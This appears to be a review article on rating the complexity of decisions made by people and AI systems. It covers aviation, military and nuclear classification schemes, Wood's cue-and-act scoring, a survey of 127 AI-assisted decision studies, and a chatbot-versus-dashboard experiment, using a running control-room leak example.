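# Measuring the Complexity of Decisions Made by Humans and AI Systems under Oversight

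## Complexity, difficulty, workload and oversight

A complexity rating estimates how much a decision demands of whoever makes it. Researchers in aviation, the armed forces and nuclear power developed most of the rating methods for situations where a pilot, commander or plant operator can have more information than they have time to take in. AI systems now recommend some decisions of this kind and carry out others, often with a human overseer who must approve, correct or stop them. The overseer's work needs a separate complexity rating.

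For example, a supervisor in the control room of an industrial plant might have ten minutes after an alarm to choose among three written emergency procedures: isolate a leaking line, cut the plant's output, or shut the plant down. She must first read twelve indications on the control panels. Ten of them, including valve positions and pump states, hold steady. The other two, the level in a cooling tank and the pressure in the line that feeds it, keep changing while she reads, so a value she noted in the second minute may be wrong by the sixth.

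This decision involves twelve indications, two of which change, and the meaning of one often depends on another. For example, a falling tank level means something different when the pump is running than when it is off. Facts like these are the same whoever makes the decision. They make up task complexity, the properties of the task itself (its information, steps, links and changes) that raise the demands on whoever does it. Each indication is an information cue, a distinct piece of information that the decision-maker must take in. Difficulty is how likely a particular person or system is to fail at the task, or how much effort it takes them. Workload is the effort a person spends or feels while doing the task, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire or by observing what the person does.

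### One task, three decision-makers

A novice supervisor reads twelve separate values, looks up what several of them mean, and tries to hold them all in mind. An experienced supervisor sees the level falling with the pump running and recognises a leak, so four or five indications form one familiar pattern. *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* (Chen, Paas and Sweller, 2023) attributes this difference to memory. Working memory holds only a few new items at once, while knowledge already organised in long-term memory can be recalled as a single unit. The word "dog" is three elements for someone learning to read English and one for a fluent reader. By the paper's count, a beginner solving 3x = 9 must process 15 symbols together, while someone who knows algebra processes far fewer.

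An AI system that receives the twelve indications as data can easily read them in time. It may fail for other reasons, for example because a sensor has drifted, or because its training data contained no case in which the level fell while the pressure rose. The number of cues may therefore be a poor measure of how difficult the emergency is for the system, though it is a fair measure for the novice. Running the system on many versions of the emergency and counting the failures would measure its difficulty directly. Ratings designed for people do not provide that number. *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2023) rated the tasks in 127 published articles on people who decide with AI help, but only for what the people had to do.

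Auditing research offers some evidence on how skill and complexity combine. *The effects of task complexity and skill on over/under‐estimation of internal control* reports an experiment in which people judged the risk that a company's internal controls would fail. High-skill participants were more accurate than low-skill participants, who consistently overestimated the risk. With repetition, the low-skill group improved on complex tasks after overestimating the risk at first, but both groups got worse on simple tasks. The decline on simple tasks doesn't fit well with the expectation that errors rise steadily with complexity. Bonner (1994) reports a related hypothesis from audit research, that experience matters more as tasks become more complex, but cautions that the tasks in those studies also differed in other ways, so it was unclear how much of the pattern came from complexity.

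Workload can diverge from both complexity and difficulty. Kyndt and colleagues, writing about students, summarise Hart and Staveland's 1988 scheme, which attributes felt workload to the mental, physical and time demands on a person, and to the person's effort, frustration and performance. Hours spent are a weak measure of workload, since time is only one part of what people feel. The experienced supervisor may find the leak decision light work on a quiet night and exhausting on a night with two other alarms, although its twelve indications are the same. A confident novice who picks the wrong procedure within a minute will report a low workload.

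### Complexity in the task and complexity in the person

Researchers have never agreed on whether complexity depends only on the task. Chen and colleagues cite a 2012 review by Liu and Li that found 24 distinct definitions. Most are objective, meaning they define complexity by the task alone, and the rest are subjective, meaning they also take into account the person doing it.

Two works from the 1980s are central to the objective tradition. In *Task complexity* (1986), Robert Wood broke every task into products (what the task yields), required acts and information cues. From these he derived component complexity (how many cues and acts there are), coordinative complexity (how the acts depend on one another) and dynamic complexity (how much either of these changes during the task). In a 1988 review, Donald Campbell attributed complexity to anything that increases the load, diversity or rate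 of change of information. His model also included the number of ways to reach an outcome, the number of outcomes a person wants, the conflicts among those outcomes, and how clearly the ways and outcomes are connected. In the control room, Wood's scheme covers the twelve cues, the steps of reading and comparing them, and the two moving values. Campbell's adds the three procedures and the conflict between protecting the plant and keeping it running.

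The great advantage of this approach is that an analyst can work from a description of the task before anyone has attempted it. For example, a plant designer can compare two panel layouts on paper. Counting cues and steps still takes judgement, and Salimzadeh and colleagues worked through 30 articles together before they settled their rules for what counts as either. More fundamentally, Chen and colleagues regard the objectivity of such measures as a flaw, because information that is highly complex for one person may be very simple for another, and a formula that leaves out the person cannot account for this difference.

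Under subjective definitions, complexity depends on both the task and the person doing it. One definition that Chen and colleagues review counts only the components that the person sees as relevant to a solution. Another makes complexity depend on the person's experience and prior knowledge. Such definitions are useful to a trainer who wants to know what a given crew will find hard, or a manager who wants to know when staff will ask for help, but less useful to someone who must rate a decision before knowing who will make it. They also have little in common. Chen and colleagues found that only two of the 24 categories refer to what the person already knows, and an assessor can only estimate that knowledge from tests or an instructor's judgement.

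Chen and colleagues propose measuring complexity by counting the elements that a person must process together, given what that person knows. By this measure, learning the symbols of the periodic table is difficult but not complex, because a student can learn each symbol separately. In Wood's scheme, however, the large number of cues is enough to raise the task's component complexity.

*Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees* (Beckmann and Goode, 2017) argues for keeping complexity and difficulty apart. Researchers in the authors' field, which studies how people learn to control computer-simulated systems, have often looked for the features of a system that go with low scores and called them sources of complexity. This reasoning is circular. Scores record how difficult people found the task, so if they also define complexity, the two words mean the same thing and an analyst can't notice a mismatch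 between them. Suppose that novices in the control room choose the right procedure as often as experts do. An analyst who had counted the cues and links independently would find this surprising and look for a cause, perhaps an alarm label that names the leaking line and lets everyone skip the reading. An analyst who had inferred complexity from the success rate would record a simple decision and see no reason to look for a cause.

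Beckmann and Goode attribute complexity to the situation as well as the task. If a panel shows only the current tank level, the supervisor has to remember earlier values, but a plot of the last ten minutes removes that need. Which indications count as cues also depends on what the person has to do. The supervisor needs the twelve indications to choose a procedure, but an engineer who must explain the leak the next morning needs a different set.

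Some researchers measure both objective and perceived complexity. Chan, Song and Yao, in *The Moderating Roles of Subjective (Perceived) and Objective Task Complexity* (2015), varied the complexity of a task and separately asked people how complex they found it. They set out to test whether perceived complexity strengthens the link between a person's motivation and their use of a computer decision aid, and whether objective complexity strengthens the link between using the aid and doing well. This division seems sensible, because a person's impression of a task could affect whether they seek help, while the benefit of the help depends more on the task itself.

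### Who decides and who checks

When the supervisor decides alone, a single rating covers her work. An AI system may instead read the same indications and recommend a procedure, which she can accept or reject. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes this as a judge-advisor system, with the person as judge and the AI as advisor. The advice changes her task. Salimzadeh and colleagues count a model's prediction as an additional cue and reviewing it as an additional step. They also count explanations, although designers add these to make the advice easier to understand.

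In the remaining arrangement, the AI system decides and a human may stop it. The system starts the shutdown procedure, and the supervisor can halt it until some point of no return. If she does nothing, the shutdown goes ahead. Instead of choosing among three procedures, she has to judge whether this one is wrong in the time the system leaves her. Both the system's choice and her check on it now need a rating, since the choice may be easy while the check is hard. The reviews by Salimzadeh and colleagues and by Raees and Papangelis both concern people who receive AI help with a decision, so their findings apply only by inference to a supervisor with a stop button.

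Reliance is a person's behavior in accepting or rejecting AI output. Trust is an attitude, and it can differ from reliance. For example, a supervisor with one minute left may follow a system she distrusts. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Raees and Papangelis link over-reliance to a belief that the system is superior, and under-reliance to people's confidence in their own ability or their aversion to algorithms. When the AI acts by itself, the equivalent errors are letting a wrong action continue and stopping a correct one.

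A simple rate of agreement with the AI conceals both errors. Suppose that the system recommends the right procedure in 90 emergencies out of 100. A supervisor who accepts everything agrees with it 100 times and is right 90 times, and she over-relies in all ten of the cases where the advice is wrong. A colleague accepts 85 of the 90 right recommendations and rejects eight of the ten wrong ones:

| | Advice right (90 cases) | Advice wrong (10 cases) |
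|---|---|---|
| Colleague accepts | 85 | 2 (over-reliance) |
| Colleague rejects | 5 (under-reliance) | 8 |

He agrees with the system only 87 times but may be right in as many as 93 emergencies. To reach 93, he must choose the correct procedure every time he rejects a wrong one, and with three procedures on the desk, each rejection leaves two to choose from.

Verification is the overseer's work of checking whether the AI's output is right. The supervisor can verify a recommendation by reading all twelve indications and making the choice again, which is about as complex as the original decision. Checking only the two or three indications that the system cites is quicker, but she may confirm the signs of a leak and miss a second fault that calls for a shutdown. If she accepts correct advice without looking at the panel, she commits no reliance error on that occasion, though she would have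 accepted wrong advice just as readily.

### Uses of a rating

Complexity measures can help assign decisions to humans or AI systems. *Model-based identification and use of task complexity factors of human integrated systems* (2012) lists 21 complexity factors, applies them to procedures in nuclear plants, and offers them as a framework for allocating tasks and designing information aids. Kiyokawa, Shirakura and colleagues (2023), in *Difficulty and Complexity Definitions for Assembly Task Allocation and Assignment*, review definitions of difficulty and complexity for dividing factory assembly work between people and robots. Assigning a decision also requires knowing how often each candidate would fail, so complexity measures are not enough on their own.

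Ratings also bear on time and staffing. Zhao argues in *A structured analysis and quantitative measurement of task complexity in human-computer interaction* that designers must consider complexity if they want to reduce mental load. If the control room supervisor needs 40 seconds for each indication, one pass through all twelve takes eight of her ten minutes, and she will need to check the two moving values again. The plant could give her a colleague to watch those two, or a display that shows them together.

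Deciding how closely to supervise an AI system is harder. Salimzadeh and colleagues note that complex tasks may increase people's need for AI help, because there is more information than they can handle, but may also leave them less able to spot the AI's mistakes. If both effects are real, a supervisor is least able to check the decisions she most wants help with. A high complexity rating is then a reason to require her approval before the system acts, and to give her time to verify the decision.

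Finally, researchers need complexity ratings to compare their studies. Salimzadeh and colleagues ask how trust in a system that predicts reoffending can be compared with trust in one that recommends films. Of the 127 articles they reviewed, they cite only three that considered complexity when designing the task. In their own ratings, they counted the same number of cues in a task on clinical decisions about children as in one on predicting the nutrients in food, although the clinical task carries high stakes and requires extensive training, while anyone can attempt the nutrition task. They therefore advise researchers to measure and report what participants know about the subject, statistics and AI.

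## Sorting decisions by type in the cockpit, military command and the control room

Two decisions with the same number of cues can make very different demands, as the clinical and nutrition tasks did. An assessor therefore identifies the type of decision before counting its parts. Judith Orasanu and Ute Fischer, who studied how airline crews make decisions, developed one of the simplest schemes for this. They split a cockpit decision into assessing the situation and choosing a course of action.

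### The cockpit scheme

*Errors in Aviation Decision Making* (Orasanu and Martin, 1998) describes the scheme and applies it to accidents. Situation assessment covers what the problem is, how much risk it carries and how much time there is to solve it. A crew that gets this part wrong may solve the wrong problem, even if it does so competently. The supervisor in the control room would have to recognise the leak, judge what it threatens, and work out that she has about ten minutes.

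The scheme then sorts the decision by the options available. A rule-based decision has one prescribed response. For example, there is a set procedure for icing conditions, and it should be clear to a trained pilot who has recognised the ice. A choice decision has several legitimate options with trade-offs. A crew that has to divert may find that one airport has the maintenance facilities they need while another offers better connections for the passengers.

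In a creative decision no suitable option exists until someone invents one. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke up, and the aircraft lost all the hydraulic pressure that moved its control surfaces. No procedure covered this, so the crew worked out how to steer by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. The aircraft crashed as it landed at Sioux City, but 184 of the 296 people aboard survived.

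Orasanu and Martin suggest that creative decisions may be the hardest because the environment gives them the least support. Flight manuals typically list what to do about a malfunction, and a crew choosing an alternate airport has real airports to compare. A crew with neither a prescribed response nor a set of options must build a solution from its goals and the conditions it faces, perhaps by analogy with something similar, and then judge whether it will work.

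Option structure also affects how confidently an analyst can call a decision wrong. Taking off overweight breaks a rule, so the error is clear. When a crew chooses between airports, the analyst can usually fault only the process, for example because the crew overlooked an option or didn't think through the consequences. A creative decision has to count as a success if it meets the goal and the main constraints, even if someone later thinks of a better one. Error rates are therefore much less meaningful for creative decisions than for rule-based ones.

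Li used six scenarios to compare four mnemonics that guide pilots through a decision, and sorted the decisions into finer types that included recognition-primed, response selection, procedural and problem-solving decisions. FOR-DEC did best for all four types, so the finer sorting did not change which mnemonic to teach, though it may be useful for other purposes.

### Accidents and the trouble with outcomes

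In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 air accidents in which the crew's behavior was a cause, and concluded that tactical decision errors had contributed to 25 of them. Orasanu and Martin re-examined those cases and found that crews commonly carried on with the original plan although conditions suggested that another course was wiser, usually when the cues were ambiguous or changing. *Risk Perception* (Orasanu, Fischer and Davison, 2002) reports that about three-quarters of the tactical decision errors were such "plan continuation errors", most of them during approach and landing.

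Orasanu and Martin suggest four causes:

- The cues are ambiguous. Weather can worsen gradually while the crew's picture of it lags behind, and a costly diversion is harder to justify on unclear evidence.
- The crew underestimates the risk. Pilots who have often landed in bad weather at an Alaskan airport expect to manage it again, and they are usually right.
- Goals conflict. Arriving on time, saving fuel and keeping the respect of other pilots can all pull against safety.
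- Nobody thinks through the consequences. Stress and shortage of time make it harder to project a situation forward, so people fall back on familiar responses.

These hypotheses cannot be tested with the accident files alone. An assessor can see ambiguous cues and conflicting goals in the task before anyone attempts it, but whether a risk is underestimated depends on who is flying.

Orasanu and Martin warn against judging a decision by its outcome. After the same decision, one aircraft may land safely through windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and the next may get into trouble. The outcome also depends on backup systems, which can make up for a poor decision, and on events that can overwhelm a good one. They acknowledge that their own evidence has this weakness, since every case came from an accident report. Nobody knows how often crews continue in similar conditions and land without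 incident. The figure of 25 in 37 therefore describes only crew-caused accidents and can't be used to estimate how dangerous it is to continue a plan.

Orasanu and colleagues avoided the problem in their later study by giving pilots two hypothetical situations with no outcome. In one, a flight already four hours late was waiting to take off with windshear possible, and 64% of the pilots chose to take off. In the other, bad weather was delaying an approach on Christmas Eve as an airport curfew drew near, and 66% chose to divert. Most of those who took the riskier course added precautions, such as using full power or asking for priority handling. Only 41% were consistently cautious or consistently bold across the two situations, so temperament explained little of the variation in their choices.

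The pilots often disagreed about what the cues meant. Those who took off read the falling reports of airspeed loss as a sign that the weather was improving, while those who waited took the variation as a sign of unstable winds. Two assessors could also disagree about how risky the take-off was, even if they agreed that it was a choice decision.

In a separate survey, the researchers asked airline pilots what had made a difficult decision difficult. The pilots often cited conflicts between safety and other goals, or a lack of good options, as when the destination has just closed and fog covers the alternate airport. Their answers give the scheme some support.

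### Eight features of decisions outside the laboratory

Psychologists had long studied decisions by giving people a fixed set of alternatives and asking them to pick one. A chapter by Orasanu and Terry Connolly in Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, argues that this leaves out most of what a fire commander or a doctor does. It lists eight features of what the field calls naturalistic decisions:

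- ill-structured problems, in which people must work out what is happening before they have any options
- uncertain and changing environments
- goals that shift, compete or lack definition
- loops of action and feedback, such as a treatment that also tests the diagnosis
- time stress
- high stakes
- several people with a part in the decision
- organisational goals and norms

Few settings have all eight features at their worst, and Orasanu and Connolly say that the list is not a strict definition. The list also has no levels, so an assessor can mark which features are present but cannot score them. Its main advantage over a count of cues is that it includes the people and the organisation around the decision-maker.

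*Harder Than the Task* (2026) develops this side for tests of AI systems by naming six organisational conditions: how the task depends on other activities, where the information sits, who has authority, when things must happen, what the incentives are, and how fast the environment changes. Authority is a useful addition because an employee may know exactly what to do but lack the right to do it, and counting cues would not reveal this.

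The US Army's research institute started a programme in 1985 to make decision research more relevant to people in the field, and sponsored the workshop that led to the book. Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, a report for the Department of Defense, explains how the approach can help system designers. A designer may learn that an operator must protect an aircraft from threats, but not that the hard decision is weighing how soon the nearest threat will arrive against how soon the nearest friendly interceptor can. Klein's company applied the approach to naval cruisers and airborne warning aircraft.

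### Recognition-primed decisions

Gary Klein's best-known finding came from interviews with fire commanders, who said they did not compare options. One commander chose each response by recognising the kind of fire he faced. He looked through a basement window and saw a fire in a laundry chute. He saw no smoke outside, so he sent crews to the floors above to put the fire out from there. The crews reported that it had already passed them. He then saw smoke under the eaves, realised that the fire had spread through the building, and switched to searching for occupants.

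Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision. In the simplest version, the person recognises a typical situation and responds in the typical way. If there is time, they first imagine carrying out the action to see whether it would work. If not, they modify it or move to the next most typical action. They consider one option at a time and take the first that is good enough.

Klein and colleagues report how often people decided this way:

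| Decision-makers | Share of decisions by recognition |
|---|---|
| Urban fire commanders, all decisions in unusual incidents | 80% |
| Expert fire commanders, unusual decisions only | 58% |
| Novice fire commanders, unusual decisions only | 46% |
| Wildfire commanders | 51% |
| Tank platoon leaders in their first ten days of training | 42% |
| Design engineers | 60% |

The 80% figure includes trivial decisions, so it is not comparable with the rest. The coding was otherwise strict, since coders classified a decision as analytical if there was any sign that someone had contrasted two options. The larger doubt is whether people can report how they decided. Klein admits that he cannot rule out unconscious comparison, and argues that the burden of proof lies with those who believe in it. That is a fair argument, but the percentages still record only what people said they did.

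If Klein's account is right, the number of options in a task can overstate the load on an expert, who may consider only one. Klein expects recognition to dominate when people are experienced, time is short and conditions are unstable. People compare options more often when the data are abstract, when parties disagree, or when they have a strong need to justify the result. Recognition can also be dangerous, for example when a commander is predicting an enemy's next move. The commander needs to find the worst possibility but may stop at the first plausible one.

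Simpson (2001), in *Naturalistic Decision Making in Aviation Environments*, applies the model to pilots, who might recognise carburettor icing from a pattern of instrument readings without reasoning it through. Simpson also cites Hammond and colleagues, who found that analysis produces fewer but more serious errors than intuition. An assessor who expects a crew to work analytically should therefore consider how serious a mistake would be as well as how likely it is.

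### Five functions in the control room

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's method for estimating human error, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System, divides a task into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. In the leak emergency, the supervisor detects the falling level, understands it by relating it to the running pump, and decides on a procedure. Someone then executes the procedure by closing the right valves. Coordination is needed if the control room must direct a separate team elsewhere in the plant.

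The division helps an analyst find where the task is hard. A display that puts the tank level and pressure side by side could make understanding easier, but it would not make an awkwardly placed valve easier to reach. The functions do not measure complexity. The Commission's method separately rates the conditions that cause trouble, then uses tables of error probabilities.

*Model-based identification and use of task complexity factors of human integrated systems* divides the operator's activity into collecting information, analysing it, selecting an action, implementing it and getting feedback. It then looks at the size, variety and order of each, along with the task's function and structure. These seven aspects and three dimensions would account for the 21 factors it lists. An analyst can then record that a task is large in information collection but simple in implementation, which a single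 total would hide.

### Sources, dimensions and ways to a solution

Campbell's 1988 model, which covers paths to a result and competing results, is more abstract and fits any task. *Examining the Moderating Effects of Work Unit Size and Task Analyzability*, a study of how leaders communicate with their teams, also describes sorting tasks by such characteristics. A diversion to another airport can have all four of Campbell's sources of complexity. There are several airports, the crew wants both safety and convenience, the most convenient airport may have the worst weather, and the forecast may be wrong. But more paths do not always make a decision harder, because if any of five airports would do, the crew can take the nearest.

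Liu and Li's 2012 review tried to bring the competing definitions together. As *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) summarises it, some researchers locate complexity in the structure of the task, some in the mental resources it requires, and others in the interaction between task, environment and operator. Liu and Li arrived at ten dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Size | How many parts the task has |
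| Variety | How many different kinds of part |
| Ambiguity | Unclear or incomplete information |
| Relationship | Dependence between parts |
| Variability | Change during the task |
| Unreliability | Inaccurate or misleading information |
| Novelty | Unfamiliar or irregular events |
| Incongruity | Parts that do not match or fit together |
| Action complexity | Mental and physical demands of acting |
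| Temporal demand | Time pressure and simultaneous work |

This is a good checklist, but it is a lot to vary in one experiment. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, which compares chat-based and graphical aids for industrial decisions, varied only the number of cues and the acts performed on them, and kept the tasks static. This made the experiment easier to control but left out the changing values that trouble the control room supervisor.

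In *Defining the analytical complexity of decision problems under uncertainty*, Gutfraind (2024) collected more than 90 strategies that engineers, military planners and others use when they cannot predict what will happen, and asked what a problem must be like for each to work. Trial and error works if the decision is reversible, and examining every action works if there are few of them. An early-warning system needs a hazard that someone can detect. He identified 19 such "pivotal properties", which concern the objectives, the available actions, time and the uncertainty.

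On this account, a problem is complex when it has few of these properties. Gutfraind compares an investor and a health official who each have ten million dollars to allocate over two years. The investor mostly wants one thing, future value, and can share the risk with others. The official must balance deaths, illness and economic damage across different groups, and cannot pass the health risks to anyone else. The official's problem is harder in these two respects, although both face great uncertainty.

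Gutfraind's proposed score multiplies a value for each property, so one property can bring the total to zero. For example, a problem with only one possible action is trivial however uncertain the future is. In the simplest version, only the number of properties matters. If each property halved the score, a problem with three would score 1/8 and a problem with six would score 1/64. Gutfraind calls such a formula arbitrary and recommends it mainly for comparing related problems. He also chose the properties by his own judgement, and the score covers finding a solution, not carrying it out.

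### Three decisions compared

The schemes cover different factors. "In part" means that a scheme touches on the factor under some other heading.

| Factor | Cockpit scheme | Naturalistic features | Nuclear functions | Campbell's sources | Liu and Li | Gutfraind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cues or parts | no | no | no | no | yes | in part |
| Links between parts | no | in part | no | in part | yes | no |
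| Change during the task | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Uncertain information | no | yes | in part | in part | yes | yes |
| Time available | yes | yes | no | no | yes | in part |
| Options | yes | in part | no | yes | in part | yes |
| Competing goals | in part | yes | no | yes | in part | yes |
| Risk or stakes | yes | yes | no | no | no | in part |
| Other people or teams | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
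| Carrying out the action | no | in part | yes | no | yes | no |

Liu and Li cover information most fully but omit stakes and other people. The cockpit scheme is quick to use and covers the options, but it would put decisions with three cues and thirty cues in the same class. An assessor could reasonably use the cockpit scheme to identify the type of decision, then take the missing factors from Liu and Li and the naturalistic features.

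The control room leak is a choice decision because the supervisor can choose among three procedures. It becomes rule-based if the plant's instructions specify which procedure to use when the level falls while the pump is running. Liu and Li's dimensions highlight the decision's twelve cues, the links between them and the two changing values. The decision looks easier under Gutfraind's properties because the hazard is detectable and there are only three actions to examine.

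The delayed take-off is also a choice decision, but with only two options, to go or to wait. It is difficult because the wind reports are ambiguous and because safety conflicts with a schedule already four hours behind. Campbell's sources of complexity cover both the conflict and the uncertain result. Reversibility also matters, because a crew that waits can still take off later but cannot go back to waiting once it has left the ground.

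*Aviation Decision Making and Situation Awareness Study* (Roth, Klein and Ernst, 2021) describes a case that is harder to classify. A US Army commander was flying soldiers to capture someone in a house. Three minutes away, he saw a wall around it that had not appeared in the images taken before the flight. The standard procedure was to land outside the wall, where there was plenty of space, but the soldiers had no ladders, and getting past the wall would give the target time to react. The decision was nominally rule-based, but following the procedure would have worked against the purpose of the mission, so the commander had to weigh it against another landing or devise another way in. The assessor should record this as a choice decision that could become creative, and note that the wall was unexpected, that the commander had three minutes and that the soldiers depended on his decision.

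## Counting information cues, steps and changes

Once an assessor knows the type of decision, they can count what it contains. Most researchers who do this for decisions made with AI help start from Wood's theory of products, acts and information cues. The arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to decide what to count as one cue or one step, and this choice can change a score by a factor of a hundred.

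### Products, acts and the weighted sum

The theory describes a product by attributes such as quantity, quality and cost, separately from the behavior that produces it. In the control room, the product is the supervisor's choice of procedure. An act is an activity with an identifiable purpose, such as comparing the tank level with the state of the pump. It is part of the task no matter who performs it.

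Only the acts and cues enter the score. The assessor still has to define the product first, because it determines which acts and cues the task requires. The total is a weighted sum of component complexity (number), coordinative complexity (dependence) and dynamic complexity (change):

TC = α × component + β × coordinative + γ × dynamic

TC is total complexity, and α, β and γ are the weights for its three parts. The theory does not set their values. Salimzadeh and colleagues found no clear account of how the three parts relate, so they report three separate numbers instead of adding them up. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* uses a weight of 1 for component complexity and 2 for coordinative complexity, and attributes these values to Wood. An assessor with enough records of past decisions could instead fit the weights to data, as researchers have done for air traffic control.

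The weights can determine which of two tasks scores as more complex. Suppose one task has 12 cues, three steps and two changing values, and another has eight cues, six steps and no changing values. With equal weights, the first scores 17 and the second 14. If each step counts three times as much as a cue, the scores become 23 and 26, and the order reverses. The order is the same under all weights only when one task is at least as high as the other on every part.

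### Rules for decisions made with AI help

Salimzadeh and colleagues turned the theory into rules for experiments in which people decide with help from an AI system. They measure component complexity by the number of distinct cues, coordinative complexity by the number of steps, and dynamic complexity by the number of cues or steps that can vary. This is simpler than the original theory because it counts steps but not the links between them, so three unrelated steps score the same as three steps that each depend on the result of the one before.

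In their worked example, a person reads a defendant's profile and judges whether the defendant will commit another crime within two years. The profile gives seven cues: race, gender, age, number of prior offences, the name of the charge, its degree, and days spent in custody. The AI system's prediction is the eighth. The person makes an initial decision, reviews the prediction and then makes a final decision, which is three steps. Nothing changes during the task, so it scores 8 for component complexity, 3 for coordinative and 0 for dynamic.

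Designers often show more than a bare prediction. The rules assign a number of cues to each addition:

| What the person sees | Cues |
|---|---|
| The AI's prediction, its uncertainty score, its overall performance, or an overview of the model | 1 each |
| Highlighting of the features that mattered most | 1 |
| The top features together with their weights | 2 |
| A counterfactual: which features would have to change, and to what values, to reverse the prediction | 2 |
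| Similar cases that all received the same prediction | 1 |
| Similar cases that received different predictions | 2 or more |
| Feedback on how well the person or the AI has done | 1 |

The assessor counts redundant information once and leaves out tutorials and questionnaires, which are not part of the decision. If an experiment has several versions, the assessor rates the one that tests the researchers' main idea. This is usually the most complex version, so scores will tend to be high.

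When a count can vary, the assessor records the smallest possible count as the fixed score and the difference between the largest and smallest as the dynamic score. For example, a person might need one step to decide alone but three if they ask for the AI's recommendation. The decision then scores 1 for coordinative complexity and 2 for dynamic complexity.

The same scoring applies to the supervisor's leak. If an AI system recommends a procedure, she has 13 cues, made up of the 12 indications and the recommendation. If she makes a choice, reviews the recommendation and chooses again, she takes three steps. Two indications keep changing, so the dynamic score is 2. Another assessor might, with some justification, treat reading each indication as a step and record 15 steps. The rules require counting the steps needed to complete the task but do not specify how finely to divide them.

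### When combinations count as cues

Some cues have to be read together, such as the tank level and the state of the pump. Salimzadeh and colleagues therefore count the relationship between features as a separate cue, so two features and their relationship make three cues. Each of n features can be in or out of a combination, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 combinations after excluding the empty one.

This number grows very fast. The seven features of the defendant's profile produce 127 cues, made up of seven single features, 21 pairs and 99 larger groups. The twelve indications in the control room would produce 4,095. The formula gives an upper limit but is a poor estimate of how many cues a person actually considers, since nobody examines thousands of combinations in ten minutes.

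The formula matters most for explanations that let a person alter the features and see how the AI's prediction changes. For seven features, the smallest count is 7 and the largest is 127, so the rules subtract one from the other and give the task a dynamic score of 120. In an experiment with seven versions of a reoffending task, the version with this kind of explanation scored 120 and the other six scored 0, although the defendant's age and record were fixed in all seven. The score of 120 came from a tool for exploring the model, whereas the supervisor's score of 2 comes from a plant that changes while she watches it. An assessor who saw only the scores would conclude that the courtroom task changes far more than the supervisor's.

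### A survey of 127 studies

Salimzadeh and colleagues applied their rules to experiments published in major human-computer interaction venues between January 2019 and August 2022. Their search returned 5,037 articles, of which 127 met their criteria. Three of the 127 had considered complexity in their design. Two of these varied the number of features that people saw, and the third compared two levels of complexity.

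The mean component score was 6.9. Apart from outliers, scores ranged from 1, for judging whether someone's attention had drifted, to 23, for a music recommendation task with many details about listeners and artists. Another 12% of tasks scored between 24 and 132. The number of steps varied widely, with a mean of 25.1 and a standard deviation of 25.9.

A task's subject did not reliably indicate its complexity. One reoffending task had a component score of 8 and another had 132, because the second also asked about loan repayment and showed 18 variables in elaborate scatter plots. Combining results on "reoffending prediction" would therefore mix tasks that require very different amounts of reading.

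Few tasks changed over time. Of the 36 tasks the researchers list as examples, 25 have a dynamic score of 0. They report that 95% of tasks scored from 0 to 2, but this figure seems to exclude outliers, since ten of the 36 examples score above 2 and the threshold for high dynamic complexity, a score of 4, marks the top quarter of tasks.

The dynamic scores that exist usually arose because participants could choose whether and when to see the AI's recommendation, which made the number of steps vary. The highest score, 1,890, went to a tool for searching videos of kitchen staff, where the queries and results differed from one use to the next. In both cases, the facts that a person has already read remain true. Most dynamic scores therefore do not reflect changes in the world, such as a tank level that changes after the supervisor reads it.

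Laboratory findings on AI assistance therefore come almost entirely from situations in which the information doesn't change. People in these experiments may catch an AI's mistake by rereading a profile, but a plant supervisor may not be able to do the same, because the readings that led to the recommendation may have changed since. It is reasonable to apply these findings to loan applications or medical images, which stay the same during the decision. For an emergency in which readings keep changing, the findings are at best a starting point, and researchers should repeat the experiments with changing values before a plant relies on the results.

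The survey also found that simple tasks resemble each other more than complex ones do. More than 93% of the tasks with few cues were low in stakes and needed no expertise, and most were recommendations or choices between two answers. The researchers think that findings generalize fairly well among tasks like these. Highly complex tasks tended to have high stakes and require expertise, but they varied in type and in the explanations they included, which makes it harder to apply results from one to another.

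### Counting the links between acts

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, the industrial study published in May 2026, follows the original theory more closely. The researchers listed the acts that each task required, counted the distinct cues needed for each act and summed the counts. They then counted one link wherever an act depended on another, and gave each link a weight of 2. They added no dynamic score because the data were fixed.

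The participants were 134 managers in manufacturing and related industries. They did three tasks with a year of synthetic factory data, using either a chatbot or a dashboard of charts and tables. The easiest task was to find the day in May when the factory consumed the most. The next was to identify which cutting machine would benefit most from an automatic power-down feature, and which would be second best. The hardest was to send a maintenance crew, a process crew and a quality crew to three machines, each from a different family, so each choice restricted the others.

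| Task | Cues, summed over acts | Links | Total score | Median time in the pilot | Accuracy in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the day | 3 | 0 | 3 | 91 seconds | 0.89 |
| Choose two machines | 7 | 1 | 9 | 184 seconds | 0.85 |
| Assign three crews | 19 | 6 | 31 | 357 seconds | 0.49 |

Accuracy ranges from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The crew task's total of 31 comes from 19 cues plus six links that each count twice.

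The scores put the tasks in the right order. In the main experiment, people took longer, reported more workload and gave less accurate answers as the score rose. But the effects did not grow in proportion to the scores. From the easiest task to the hardest, the score rose about tenfold while the pilot time rose about fourfold. Accuracy fell by five percentage points between the first two tasks and then by 36 points. The researchers suggest that people may at first cope with added complexity by taking more time, until the extra time is no longer enough.

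The chatbot helped most with the easiest task. Managers took 81 seconds on average with the chatbot and 118 with the dashboard, and scored 0.93 with the chatbot and 0.86 with the dashboard. On the crew task, they took 380 seconds with the chatbot and 339 with the dashboard, and scored 0.47 and 0.50 respectively, but neither difference was statistically reliable. Chatbot users reported less workload overall, though this advantage also shrank after the first task. This may be because a dashboard keeps many values in view, while a person using a chatbot has to remember earlier answers or scroll back to check them. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so the comparison may not hold for newer systems.

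Although the managers who used the chatbot needed less effort, they were about as willing to act on its answers alone as the other group was to act on the dashboard alone. They were more willing than the dashboard group to act after checking the information with another analytical tool. The study measured stated intentions, using questions that the researchers had not yet validated.

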